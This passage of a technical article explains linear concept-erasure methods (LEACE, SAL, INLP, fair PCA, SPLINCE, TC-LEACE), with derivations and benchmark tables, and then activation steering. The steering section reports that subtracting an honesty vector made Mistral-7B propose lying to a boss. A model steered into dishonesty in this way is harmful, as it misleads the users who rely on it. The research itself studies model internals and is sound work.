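The earlier methods used orthogonal projections because they move each point the shortest distance onto a given line or plane. However, the condition $PA=0$ determines only what the edit deletes, not which line or plane the points move onto. In the example, SAL moves every point onto the vertical axis, while LEACE moves every point onto the line through $(2,9)$, which follows the correlation between the coordinates.

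The factor $\tfrac29$ is the slope from regressing the first coordinate on the second: their covariance, 2, divided by the second coordinate's variance, 9. LEACE replaces the deleted part with its best linear prediction from the rest of the activation. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so this prediction does not restore linear information about the label. The better the rest of the activation predicts the deleted part, the smaller LEACE's edit is relative to SAL's. Here it is 22 per cent smaller. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, with $x_2 = x_1 + z$ and $x_1$ independent of the label, it is half the size. With two classes, the two edits are the same only when the direction between the means is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, because the rest of the activation then does not help predict the deleted part.

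LEACE is the smallest affine edit that does not need to know an example's label. If the label is available when the edit runs, a smaller one exists. In a blog post on this case, EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derives

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - A\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}(z-\nu),$$

where $\Sigma_{zz}$ is the covariance matrix of the label, or its pseudoinverse replaces the inverse if necessary. This subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label predicts about the activation. In the running example it subtracts $z$ from the first coordinate, which shifts the two classes onto each other at a mean squared change of only 1. The drawback is that the edit itself depends on the label and can leave traces of it. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE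 cannot add information about the label in this way, because it applies the same function to every example.

The advantage of a smaller edit also depends on how the edited representations are used. In the example, SAL leaves $(0, x_2)$ and LEACE leaves $(\tfrac29x_2, x_2)$, which contain the same information, $x_2$. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove more generally that if two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions from either output. Where the projection sends points matters when the classifier is retrained with a penalty on large weights, or when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model.

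### What follows for earlier methods

The theorem explains why several older methods work, even though their inventors had not proved that they achieve linear guardedness.

Full-rank SAL deletes every left singular vector with a non-zero singular value, so $PA=0$. Belrose and colleagues also say that SAL's experiments used one-hot labels, which supports the earlier explanation of why Shao and colleagues needed two directions for a two-class attribute.

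Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracts one class mean from the other and removes the resulting direction with an orthogonal projection. This makes the means equal, which is the second condition of the theorem. For $n$ classes, the method needs $n-1$ directions. Fair PCA looks for high-variance directions after excluding those that covary with the group label. Kleindessner and colleagues show that this exclusion is equivalent to requiring equal group means after the projection.

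For a label with two values, SAL and Mean Projection are the same method. EleutherAI proves that, for any number of classes, each column of $A$ is a multiple of the difference between one class's mean and the mean of all the other examples. With two classes there is only one such difference, up to sign, so the SVD gives a single direction, which can also be computed without an SVD by subtracting one class mean from the other.

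Removing a single direction, the difference between the class means, is enough because every useful linear predictor relies on it. In another blog post, EleutherAI proves that if a linear predictor beats the best constant guess, its weight vector has a positive inner product with this difference. This holds for convex losses that fall as the prediction moves towards the correct class. If the difference is zero, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

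The experiments with Mean Projection fit this account. On GloVe vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6 per cent with one projection, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same accuracy. They also compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each edit. Mean Projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, and the full INLP procedure changed 43.

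INLP's one apparent advantage was that it raised the correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas Mean Projection raised it only to 0.385. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed Mean Projection with 34 random projections, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's improvement therefore seems to come from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from removing gender.

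An edit must delete as many directions as the rank of $A$. For a one-hot label with $k$ classes, this is at most $k-1$, because the columns of $A$ add up to zero. LEACE also works for continuous concepts if the loss is squared error, but the rank can then be much higher. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the "concept" is an entire second embedding and the cross-covariance matrix is invertible. Some of the covariances are small, but exact erasure must remove them too. Only $P=0$ satisfies $PA=0$, so LEACE deletes the whole representation.

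### Removing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's last-layer representations of the same kind of biographies used in the SAL experiments. LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy on gender to chance by deleting one dimension. RLACE, which finds an orthogonal projection by gradient-based optimisation against a classifier, came close. INLP did not, even in versions that deleted up to 100 dimensions.

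The effect on profession prediction was as follows:

| | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before the edit, the gap in each profession had a correlation of 0.867 with the share of women in it. LEACE reduced this to 0.392. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, while improving accuracy by less than one percentage point.

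This is consistent with the theorem. LEACE makes the average activation the same for women and men over the whole dataset, but the TPR gap compares women and men within one profession, where their averages can still differ. A retrained classifier can pick up those differences, so linear guardedness does not guarantee a small TPR gap. If the classifier was refitted without regularisation, SAL would have produced the same gap, since by the result of Holstege and colleagues the predictions would have been identical.

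### Removing parts of speech

Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. In amnesic probing, they delete the concept from the activations and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting words. A drop in performance is evidence that the model relies on the concept only if the edit does little other damage.

Belrose and colleagues applied this test to 18 parts of speech in BERT, editing one layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17, the number of classes minus one. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The choice of method also affects where the concept appears to matter. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11.

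The number of rounds that iterative erasure needs can depend on the coordinate system, so 360 should not be read as the number of dimensions that BERT uses for parts of speech. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) construct a concept that lies along a single direction, and prove that an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can raise the number of rounds from one to two. The figure of 17 does not change under such transformations, but it mostly reflects how many categories the label has.

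Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three grammatical properties. As a control, they deleted equally many random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any edit. Afterwards it was, in per cent:

| Property (classes) | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
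|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency (41) | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so INLP's result is not evidence about grammar. This is expected because INLP used 779 and 765 directions, and standard BERT has only 768 dimensions. With Mean Projection and LEACE, deleting the property always did more damage than deleting random directions.

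Mean Projection and LEACE should delete the same subspace, and classifiers trained to recover the deleted properties did about equally badly after both. But removing syntactic dependency lowered word-prediction accuracy by 14.6 percentage points with Mean Projection and 7.3 with LEACE. BERT's later layers were frozen, so their output depended on where each method moved the activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying Mean Projection first because it takes less compute.

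### Scrubbing every layer

Editing one layer may not be enough, because later layers can compute the concept again from the surrounding words. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations at all later layers, so they work from the first layer to the last, fitting LEACE to each layer's activations and editing them before running the next layer.

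They scrubbed parts of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about four million tokens for fitting and as many for evaluation. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech labels. The results below are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column shows a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
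|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

At first, scrubbing with LEACE made some models' activations grow until the output was no longer a number. On the data used for fitting, LEACE cannot increase the total variance, because the part it keeps is uncorrelated with the part it deletes. The growth presumably came from numerical error with nearly singular covariance matrices, or from inputs unlike the fitting data. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the computed variance rose. Both matrices send $A$ to zero, so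 any mixture does too.

For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte and SAL by 2.55. Both edits remove all the linear information about parts of speech at each layer, so the difference of 1.51 bits per byte must come from other changes to the activations. Someone who had used only SAL would have attributed the whole increase to parts of speech. If the LEACE figure is the true effect, this would overstate their causal role in the model's predictions by a factor of about two and a half.

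The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from using an orthogonal projection, because SAL as tested also lacks the constant term $b$ that keeps the mean activation in place, so it shifts the mean at every layer. The LEACE figure may also be too high. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that. The random deletions can't rule this out, because they match LEACE in the number of dimensions deleted but not in the size of the change.

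## How can an edit keep the information a task needs?

The guardedness condition $PA=0$ does not determine what else an edit preserves. LEACE changes the original activations as little as possible, regardless of the task they will be used for. When the attribute is correlated with a task's label, the deleted directions carry information about both, so the edit can remove information the task needs.

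Take a dataset with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, where 80 per cent of the surgeons are men and 80 per cent of the nurses are women. Let $y$ be $+1$ for surgeons and $-1$ for nurses, and let $z$ be $+1$ for men and $-1$ for women. The activation has one coordinate for each:

$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = z + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance one. The correlation between $y$ and $z$ is 0.6, so the cross-covariance with gender is $A=(0.6,\,1)$ and the cross-covariance with profession, which we can call $T$, is $(1,\,0.6)$. Deleting the direction $A$ leaves one dimension. Whatever else a linear edit does, its output can then depend only on

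$$t = x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 = y - 0.6\,z + \text{noise}.$$

The average of $t$ is zero for both men and women, as guardedness requires. But $t$ predicts profession less well than $x_1$ did, because the edit subtracted part of the gender coordinate and so added that coordinate's noise.

### Keeping variance: fair PCA

Fair PCA adds the guardedness condition to ordinary PCA. Kleindessner and colleagues look for $k$ orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, that keep as much variance as possible without covarying with the attribute:

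$$\max_U \; \mathrm{tr}(U^\top C U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I, \quad U^\top A = 0.$$

The paper's objective uses the uncentred second moment, which equals $C$ if the data have mean zero. The solution takes two steps. The first is to find a matrix $R$ whose columns form an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to the columns of $A$. Every $U$ that satisfies the constraints has the form $R\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ has orthonormal columns. Substituting this into the objective gives $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^\top R^\top C R\,\Lambda)$, and maximizing this is ordinary PCA on the smaller matrix $R^\top C R$. The second step is therefore to take the top $k$ eigenvectors of that matrix as the columns of $\Lambda$.

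With two groups and $k=d-1$, fair PCA keeps the same subspace as SAL with proper centring. With a smaller $k$, fair PCA also compresses the data, which SAL does not do.

Kleindessner and colleagues originally wanted a projection from which no function could predict the attribute, but such a projection need not exist. Suppose one group sits at the origin of a plane and the other is spread around a circle. When the data are projected onto any line through the origin, the first group lands on zero and almost none of the second does, so testing for zero tells them apart. They therefore settled for zero covariance with the attribute, and offered a variant that also makes the groups' covariance matrices similar. After removing this covariance, the variant keeps only directions along which the two groups' variances are close, and runs PCA on those.

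The methods were tested on Adult Income, a dataset with 97 features, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap below is the difference between two demographic groups in the share of people predicted to be high earners. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. All rows use $k=10$, and the kernel classifier is a nonlinear support vector machine.

| Method | Variance kept | Linear accuracy | Linear gap | Kernel accuracy | Kernel gap |
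|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.8% | 82.7% | 0.18 | 93.6% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3% | 0.04 | 93.4% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA, similar covariances | 12.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 86.9% | 0.09 |
| INLP | 10.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 89.0% | 0.10 |

Fair PCA kept most of the variance and removed most of the linear classifier's gap, but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The kernel classifier's gap stayed at 0.16. The two perfect scores in the linear column are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody has a gap of zero and is still right for the roughly 75.1 per cent of people in the dataset who are not high earners.

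The clearest advantage of fair PCA is speed. On synthetic data with 800 dimensions it took less than half a second, while INLP took about 1,270 seconds and RLACE about 260. An older version of fair PCA based on semidefinite programming took more than 2,000 seconds with only 100 dimensions.

### The other fair PCA

Other work uses the name "fair PCA" for a different goal. PCA may describe one group less accurately than another, for instance because the group is small and varies along directions of its own. Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, try to equalise the groups' reconstruction errors (the average squared distance between a group's points and their projections).

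Call the group that PCA describes better $a$ and the other $b$. Their objective is a weighted sum of the overall error and the difference between the groups' errors:

$$\min_U \; \alpha\,\mathrm{err}(U) + (1-\alpha)\big(\mathrm{err}_b(U) - \mathrm{err}_a(U)\big).$$

A group's error is its total variance minus the variance that the projection keeps. Minimising the objective therefore means maximising $\mathrm{tr}(U^\top \hat C U)$ with

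$$\hat C = \alpha C + (1-\alpha)(C_b - C_a),$$

where $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the two groups' second-moment matrices after centring the whole dataset. The solution is the top eigenvectors of $\hat C$. (The theorem in the paper has $C_a - C_b$, which looks like a sign error, since it would favour the group that PCA already describes better. The earlier lines of the proof lead to the order used here.) A one-dimensional search then finds the $\alpha$ that brings the two errors closest together. A constrained version of the search also rules out any solution that leaves either group with a larger error than group $b$ had under ordinary PCA.

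Equalising reconstruction errors across groups doesn't hide group membership, because two groups with equal errors can still have different means that make them trivial to tell apart. Kleindessner and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on three real datasets, and its demographic parity gaps were much larger than those of the methods designed to remove group information. From here on, "fair PCA" means the version that equalises group means.

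### Keeping covariance with the task: SPLINCE

A projection that keeps variance may still lose what a task needs. If the task is known in advance, an edit can protect it directly. The method SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues called SPLICE in an earlier version, makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies two constraints:

$$PA = 0, \qquad PT = T.$$

The edit must satisfy the usual guardedness condition and keep the covariance between the activations and the task label exactly the same. Both conditions can hold as long as, after whitening, the column spaces of $A$ and $T$ share no direction. For two binary labels, this only means that $A$ and $T$ must not be parallel.

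The solution is an oblique projection. With $W = C^{-1/2}$ as before, it is

$$P = W^{-1}\, V (U^\top V)^{-1} U^\top\, W.$$

Here the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of the space orthogonal to the columns of $WA$. The columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis of the space the edit should preserve, which is spanned by the columns of $WT$ and every direction orthogonal to both $WA$ and $WT$. The formula satisfies the first constraint because $U^\top WA=0$. It satisfies the second because the middle part, $V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top$, leaves any combination of the columns of $V$ unchanged. LEACE has the same form with $V=U$, so the two methods coincide exactly when $WA$ and $WT$ are orthogonal.

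In the surgeon example, SPLINCE and LEACE give

$$P_{\text{SPLINCE}}\,x \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.56\\0.94\end{pmatrix} t, \qquad P_{\text{LEACE}}\,x = \begin{pmatrix}0.82\\-0.30\end{pmatrix} t.$$

The SPLINCE and LEACE outputs both contain only $t$, so an unregularised linear classifier refitted on either makes the same predictions. SPLINCE stretches the task information that survives but doesn't recover any that was lost. Its output is about twice as long as LEACE's, so a classifier with a penalty on large weights can use $t$ with smaller weights and so a smaller penalty. The stretching also changes the activation more. The mean squared change is 6.6 for SPLINCE and 2.5 for LEACE, while deleting the whole activation would change it by only 4.

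In their first test of SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors' biographies, removed gender information from the last layer and refitted a penalised logistic regression. They varied the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. When the training correlation was strong, SPLINCE had higher accuracy than LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the worst-off combination of profession and gender. The same happened when they removed language information from a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French.

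A second test, on frozen language models, used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that a Llama model continues with "he" rather than "she". Each profession has a stereotype score (high for plumber, low for nurse) and a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). The edits removed the stereotype score from the last layer, and SPLINCE also had to preserve the covariance with the factual score. A regression estimated how much each score affects the odds. Each number below is the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

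| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the preference for stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most factual information. But SPLINCE also changed the size of the factual effect, raising the factor by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowering it by 29 per cent in Llama 3. Every stereotype factor was below 1 after editing, so the edited models slightly favour the pronoun that goes against the stereotype.

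Preserving a covariance is different from preserving an effect, and this may explain part of the pattern. Suppose that both scores have variance one and a positive correlation $r$. After SPLINCE, the log-odds have zero covariance with the stereotype score and an unchanged covariance $c$ with the factual score. A regression on both scores then has the coefficients

$$\beta_{\text{fact}} = \frac{c}{1-r^2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{stereo}} = \frac{-r\,c}{1-r^2}.$$

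When $c$ is positive, the stereotype coefficient must be negative, which gives a factor below 1. Before the edit, the factual coefficient was $(c - r s)/(1-r^2)$, where $s$ is the original covariance with the stereotype score. Removing a positive $s$ therefore raises the coefficient. The calculation does not explain the fall in Llama 3. Estimation error may contribute to it, because the constraints hold exactly only on the data used for fitting.

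SPLINCE also outperformed the other projections on Winobias, a test of whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to, but only in two of three Llama models. Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when preserving $T$ helps. The surgeon example suggests one reason for caution, since SPLINCE has to stretch the activations further as $A$ and $T$ become more alike, which is also when a task most needs protection.

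### What remains within each class

The negative stereotype coefficient is an instance of a general problem. In the surgeon example, $t$ averages zero for men and for women, but among surgeons it averages 0.4 for men and 1.6 for women. Someone who knows that a person is a surgeon can therefore still use $t$ to guess their gender.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study from November 2026, proves that this is unavoidable for any edit that guards the attribute over the whole dataset and keeps a linear signal for a correlated task. The reason is the law of total covariance:

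$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x,z\mid y)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y],\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]\big).$$

The last term is non-zero whenever the task classes have different average activations and different shares of the attribute. If the total is zero, the covariance within classes must cancel this term. For $t$, the two terms are $-0.384$ and $+0.384$. The same cancellation occurs with SPLINCE, since it preserves the task signal in full. A perfect nonlinear eraser has a similar limit. If the eraser's output is independent of gender but still informative about profession, it must depend on gender among people of the same profession.

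The study calls the remaining information conditional leakage and distinguishes it from what the task label itself reveals. For example, guessing "man" for every surgeon in this dataset is right 80 per cent of the time, and no edit to the activations can prevent that guess because it doesn't use them.

Some edits create leakage where there was none. Suppose the activation consisted only of $x_1$, which carries no information about gender once the profession is known. The label-dependent edit that EleutherAI derived would subtract $0.6z$ from it. The overall means for men and women would then be equal, but male surgeons would average 0.4 and female surgeons 1.6. A randomly chosen female surgeon would have a higher value than a randomly chosen male surgeon 80 per cent of the time.

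### Demographic parity or equal error rates?

To remove this leakage, an edit has to delete the covariance with the attribute inside each task class. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the cross-covariances between activations and attribute in the two classes. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the method proposed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, is the smallest affine edit that sends both to zero:

$$x \mapsto x - W^{-1}\,\Pi_c\,W(x-\mu),$$

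where $\Pi_c$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $Wc_0$ and $Wc_1$. It removes at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires both labels for every example, but applying it requires neither.

In the surgeon example, $c_0$ and $c_1$ both point along $(0,1)$, so TC-LEACE deletes the gender coordinate and keeps everything in $x_1$. A least-squares classifier trained to recognise surgeons then gives these results:

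| Edit | Accuracy | Male surgeons found | Female surgeons found | Men classified as surgeons | Women classified as surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.0% | 72.4% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Whole dataset (LEACE, SAL, SPLINCE) | 69.0% | 63.4% | 91.5% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Within professions (TC-LEACE) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70.5% | 29.5% |

Erasure over the whole dataset comes close to demographic parity but doesn't reach it exactly, because equal means do not make the two distributions equal. It does this by making the classifier miss more than a third of the male surgeons, and it reverses the original true positive rate (TPR) gap and makes it larger. Erasure within professions makes the error rates equal, but the classifier still labels far more men than women as surgeons because the dataset contains more male surgeons.

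In fairness research, "equal opportunity" means equal true positive rates across groups, and "equalised odds" also requires equal false positive rates. Kleindessner and colleagues suggest aiming for equal opportunity by fitting the fair PCA projection only on examples with a positive task label. TC-LEACE covers both classes, so it corresponds to equalised odds, though only at the level of averages. The error rates match exactly here because the noise is the same for everyone.

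When the groups differ in their share of positives, an edit cannot achieve both kinds of fairness without making the classifier useless. The choice between them depends on whether the classifier should reproduce the correlation in the data. If the labels are past hiring decisions that may have been biased, there is a stronger case for demographic parity. If they are correct medical diagnoses, it makes little sense to miss real cases to equalise the totals.

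### Chest X-rays and faces

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The guarded attribute is whether the image shows a chest tube, which means the patient has already been treated. About 88 per cent of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The activations come from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

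The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. "Same diagnosis" means comparing only patients who both have a pneumothorax or both do not.

| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
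| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The LEACE activations would have passed a common check as safe, because the best classifier given only those activations predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable with an AUROC of 0.771. As in the surgeon example, the linear pneumothorax classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones before the edit, but detected untreated cases more easily after it.

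TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost under LEACE, but it did not improve privacy. Leakage within a diagnosis was about the same for the best classifiers and slightly higher for linear ones, even though TC-LEACE is supposed to remove linear leakage. The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit, and very few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 examples for estimating one of the two directions. When the experimenters fitted the edits on the same images that they released, a linear classifier scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. TC-LEACE therefore removes more linear leakage from the data used to fit it, but on new patients the sampling error is larger than this difference.

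The study also tried a published method that, like EleutherAI's edit, depends on each example's label, but this method made the leakage worse. Across three encoders, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis rose from 0.80–0.88 to 0.88–0.95.

A second experiment used 85 pairs of attributes, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most of these pairs are only weakly correlated. After LEACE, between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the conditional leakage remained, mostly because neural networks could still use nonlinear information. TC-LEACE harmed linear task classifiers less than LEACE on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all of the improvement came from the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. On the most weakly correlated third, TC-LEACE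 did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one.

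## How does PCA find a direction for steering?

Erasure deletes a direction from the activations, whereas steering pushes the activations along one. While the model generates text, an engineer adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations at one or more layers:

$$h \mapsto h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should promote the concept and a negative one should suppress it. The effect depends heavily on the strength. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, from vgel.me, subtracted an honesty vector from Mistral-7B's activations, then asked the model what to tell a boss after partying late and missing the start of work. At a strength of 1.5, the reply included the claim that the party had been a work event, and at 2 it included the claim that the sky had been green.

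### Two ways to compute the vector

The two common ways to find $v$ are the difference of means and PCA. Both can start from pairs of prompts that differ in the concept. For honesty, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used pairs in which one prompt told a chat model to pretend to be an honest person and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person, with the same statement after each instruction. Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the two activations from pair $i$, and let $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$.

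The difference of means is the average of these differences over $n$ pairs:

$$m = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding $m$ brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\|d-v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|d-m\|^2 + \|m-v\|^2.$$

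Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v=m$. This is true of the mean of any data, so it does not show that adding $m$ changes the model's behaviour.

Zou and colleagues call their PCA method linear artificial tomography (LAT). It has four steps:

1. Put each example into a template, run the model and record an activation, usually at the last token.
2. Pair the activations, subtract one from the other and rescale each difference to unit length. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.
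3. Take the top principal component of the differences.
4. Project labelled examples onto this component. If the positive examples have lower scores than the negative ones, reverse its sign.

Step 4 is necessary because PCA does not determine the sign of the direction. This step requires a few labels, although Zou and colleagues describe the search for the direction itself as unsupervised. With the difference of means, the sign comes from the labels that mark which prompt in each pair is positive.

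The directions PCA can find depend on how the examples are paired in step 2 and on the signs of their differences. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues match the two prompts and reverse the sign of every other difference. For concepts such as the pleasantness of a scenario, they often pair examples at random.

### When do the two methods agree?

Write each difference as $d_i = m + e_i$, where the $e_i$ average zero and have covariance matrix $S$. Ordinary PCA subtracts $m$ and decomposes $S$, so the vector that the difference of means would have used is gone before PCA begins. An uncentred SVD keeps it, because it decomposes

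$$\frac1n\sum_i d_id_i^\top = S + mm^\top.$$

Reversing every other difference has almost the same effect as not centring them. After the reversal, the differences average about zero, so subtracting their mean removes very little, and their covariance matrix is approximately $S + mm^\top$. The PCA on gendered word pairs in the first debiasing method also kept the mean difference $m$, because it centred each pair separately.

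The uncentred SVD gives exactly the direction of $m$ if $m$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and $\|m\|^2$ plus its eigenvalue exceeds every other eigenvalue of $S$. In practice, the shift the pairs share must be large compared with how much the pairs vary around it. Centred PCA gives the direction of $m$ only if the differences vary most along $m$. This happens when the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they express the concept. If $d_i = c_i v$ with a varying strength $c_i$, then $S$ is a multiple of $vv^\top$ and PCA recovers $v$.

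If every pair has the same difference, $S$ is zero and centred PCA has no top component. Im and Li use this case to argue against PCA, but their argument does not apply to the version with alternating signs, which would recover the direction perfectly.

The running example shows how much well-matched pairs matter. Its class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so $m=(2,0)$. The table gives the unit vector each method finds when the noise within a pair has a correlation of 0.95, as it might for closely matched prompts, and when the noise is uncorrelated.

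| Noise correlation within pairs | Difference of means | Uncentred SVD | Centred PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.00, 0.06)$ | $(0.23, 0.97)$ |
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.29, 0.96)$ | $(0.23, 0.97)$ |

The uncentred SVD gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the pairs are closely matched. With unmatched pairs, both the uncentred SVD and centred PCA pick out the direction of the irrelevant second coordinate. Better matching does not help centred PCA here, because it shrinks the noise without changing the noise's direction.

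If LAT pairs examples at random, regardless of class, it is equivalent to ordinary PCA on the activations, apart from the rescaling to unit length. The difference between two independent activations has mean zero and covariance $2C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the activations, and $2C$ has the same eigenvectors as $C$. LAT with random pairs therefore works only if the template makes the concept dominate the variance.

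PCA sometimes finds a direction that tracks the intended concept. Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three Llama 2 chat models chose the answer they gave the highest probability, they were right 32.3 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 47.2 per cent when the models were asked to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. It rose to between 56.8 and 60.7 per cent, depending on the examples used to find LAT's truthfulness direction, when the researchers chose the answer whose activation scored highest along that direction. They only read the models' activations in this test and did not steer the models.

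### The centring fault in repeng

The recipe that vgel.me gives for repeng is to subtract the negative activations from the positive ones and run PCA on the results. It does not mention alternating the signs. A 2026 blog post, *Two bugs in repeng*, reports what can go wrong. Its author wanted a vector for a single concept, so the positive prompt was always the same ("Tell me about oceans.") while the negative prompt varied over a list of unrelated words. In that case $h^+$ is constant, and centring gives

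$$d_i - m = -(h_i^- - \bar h^-),$$

where $\bar h^-$ is the mean of the negative activations. The positive prompt has cancelled out completely, and PCA returns the main direction of variation among the unrelated words.

The measurements match the algebra. At every layer, repeng's vector had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the top component of the negative activations alone. When repeng's vector was computed separately on two halves of the data, the two results had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means.

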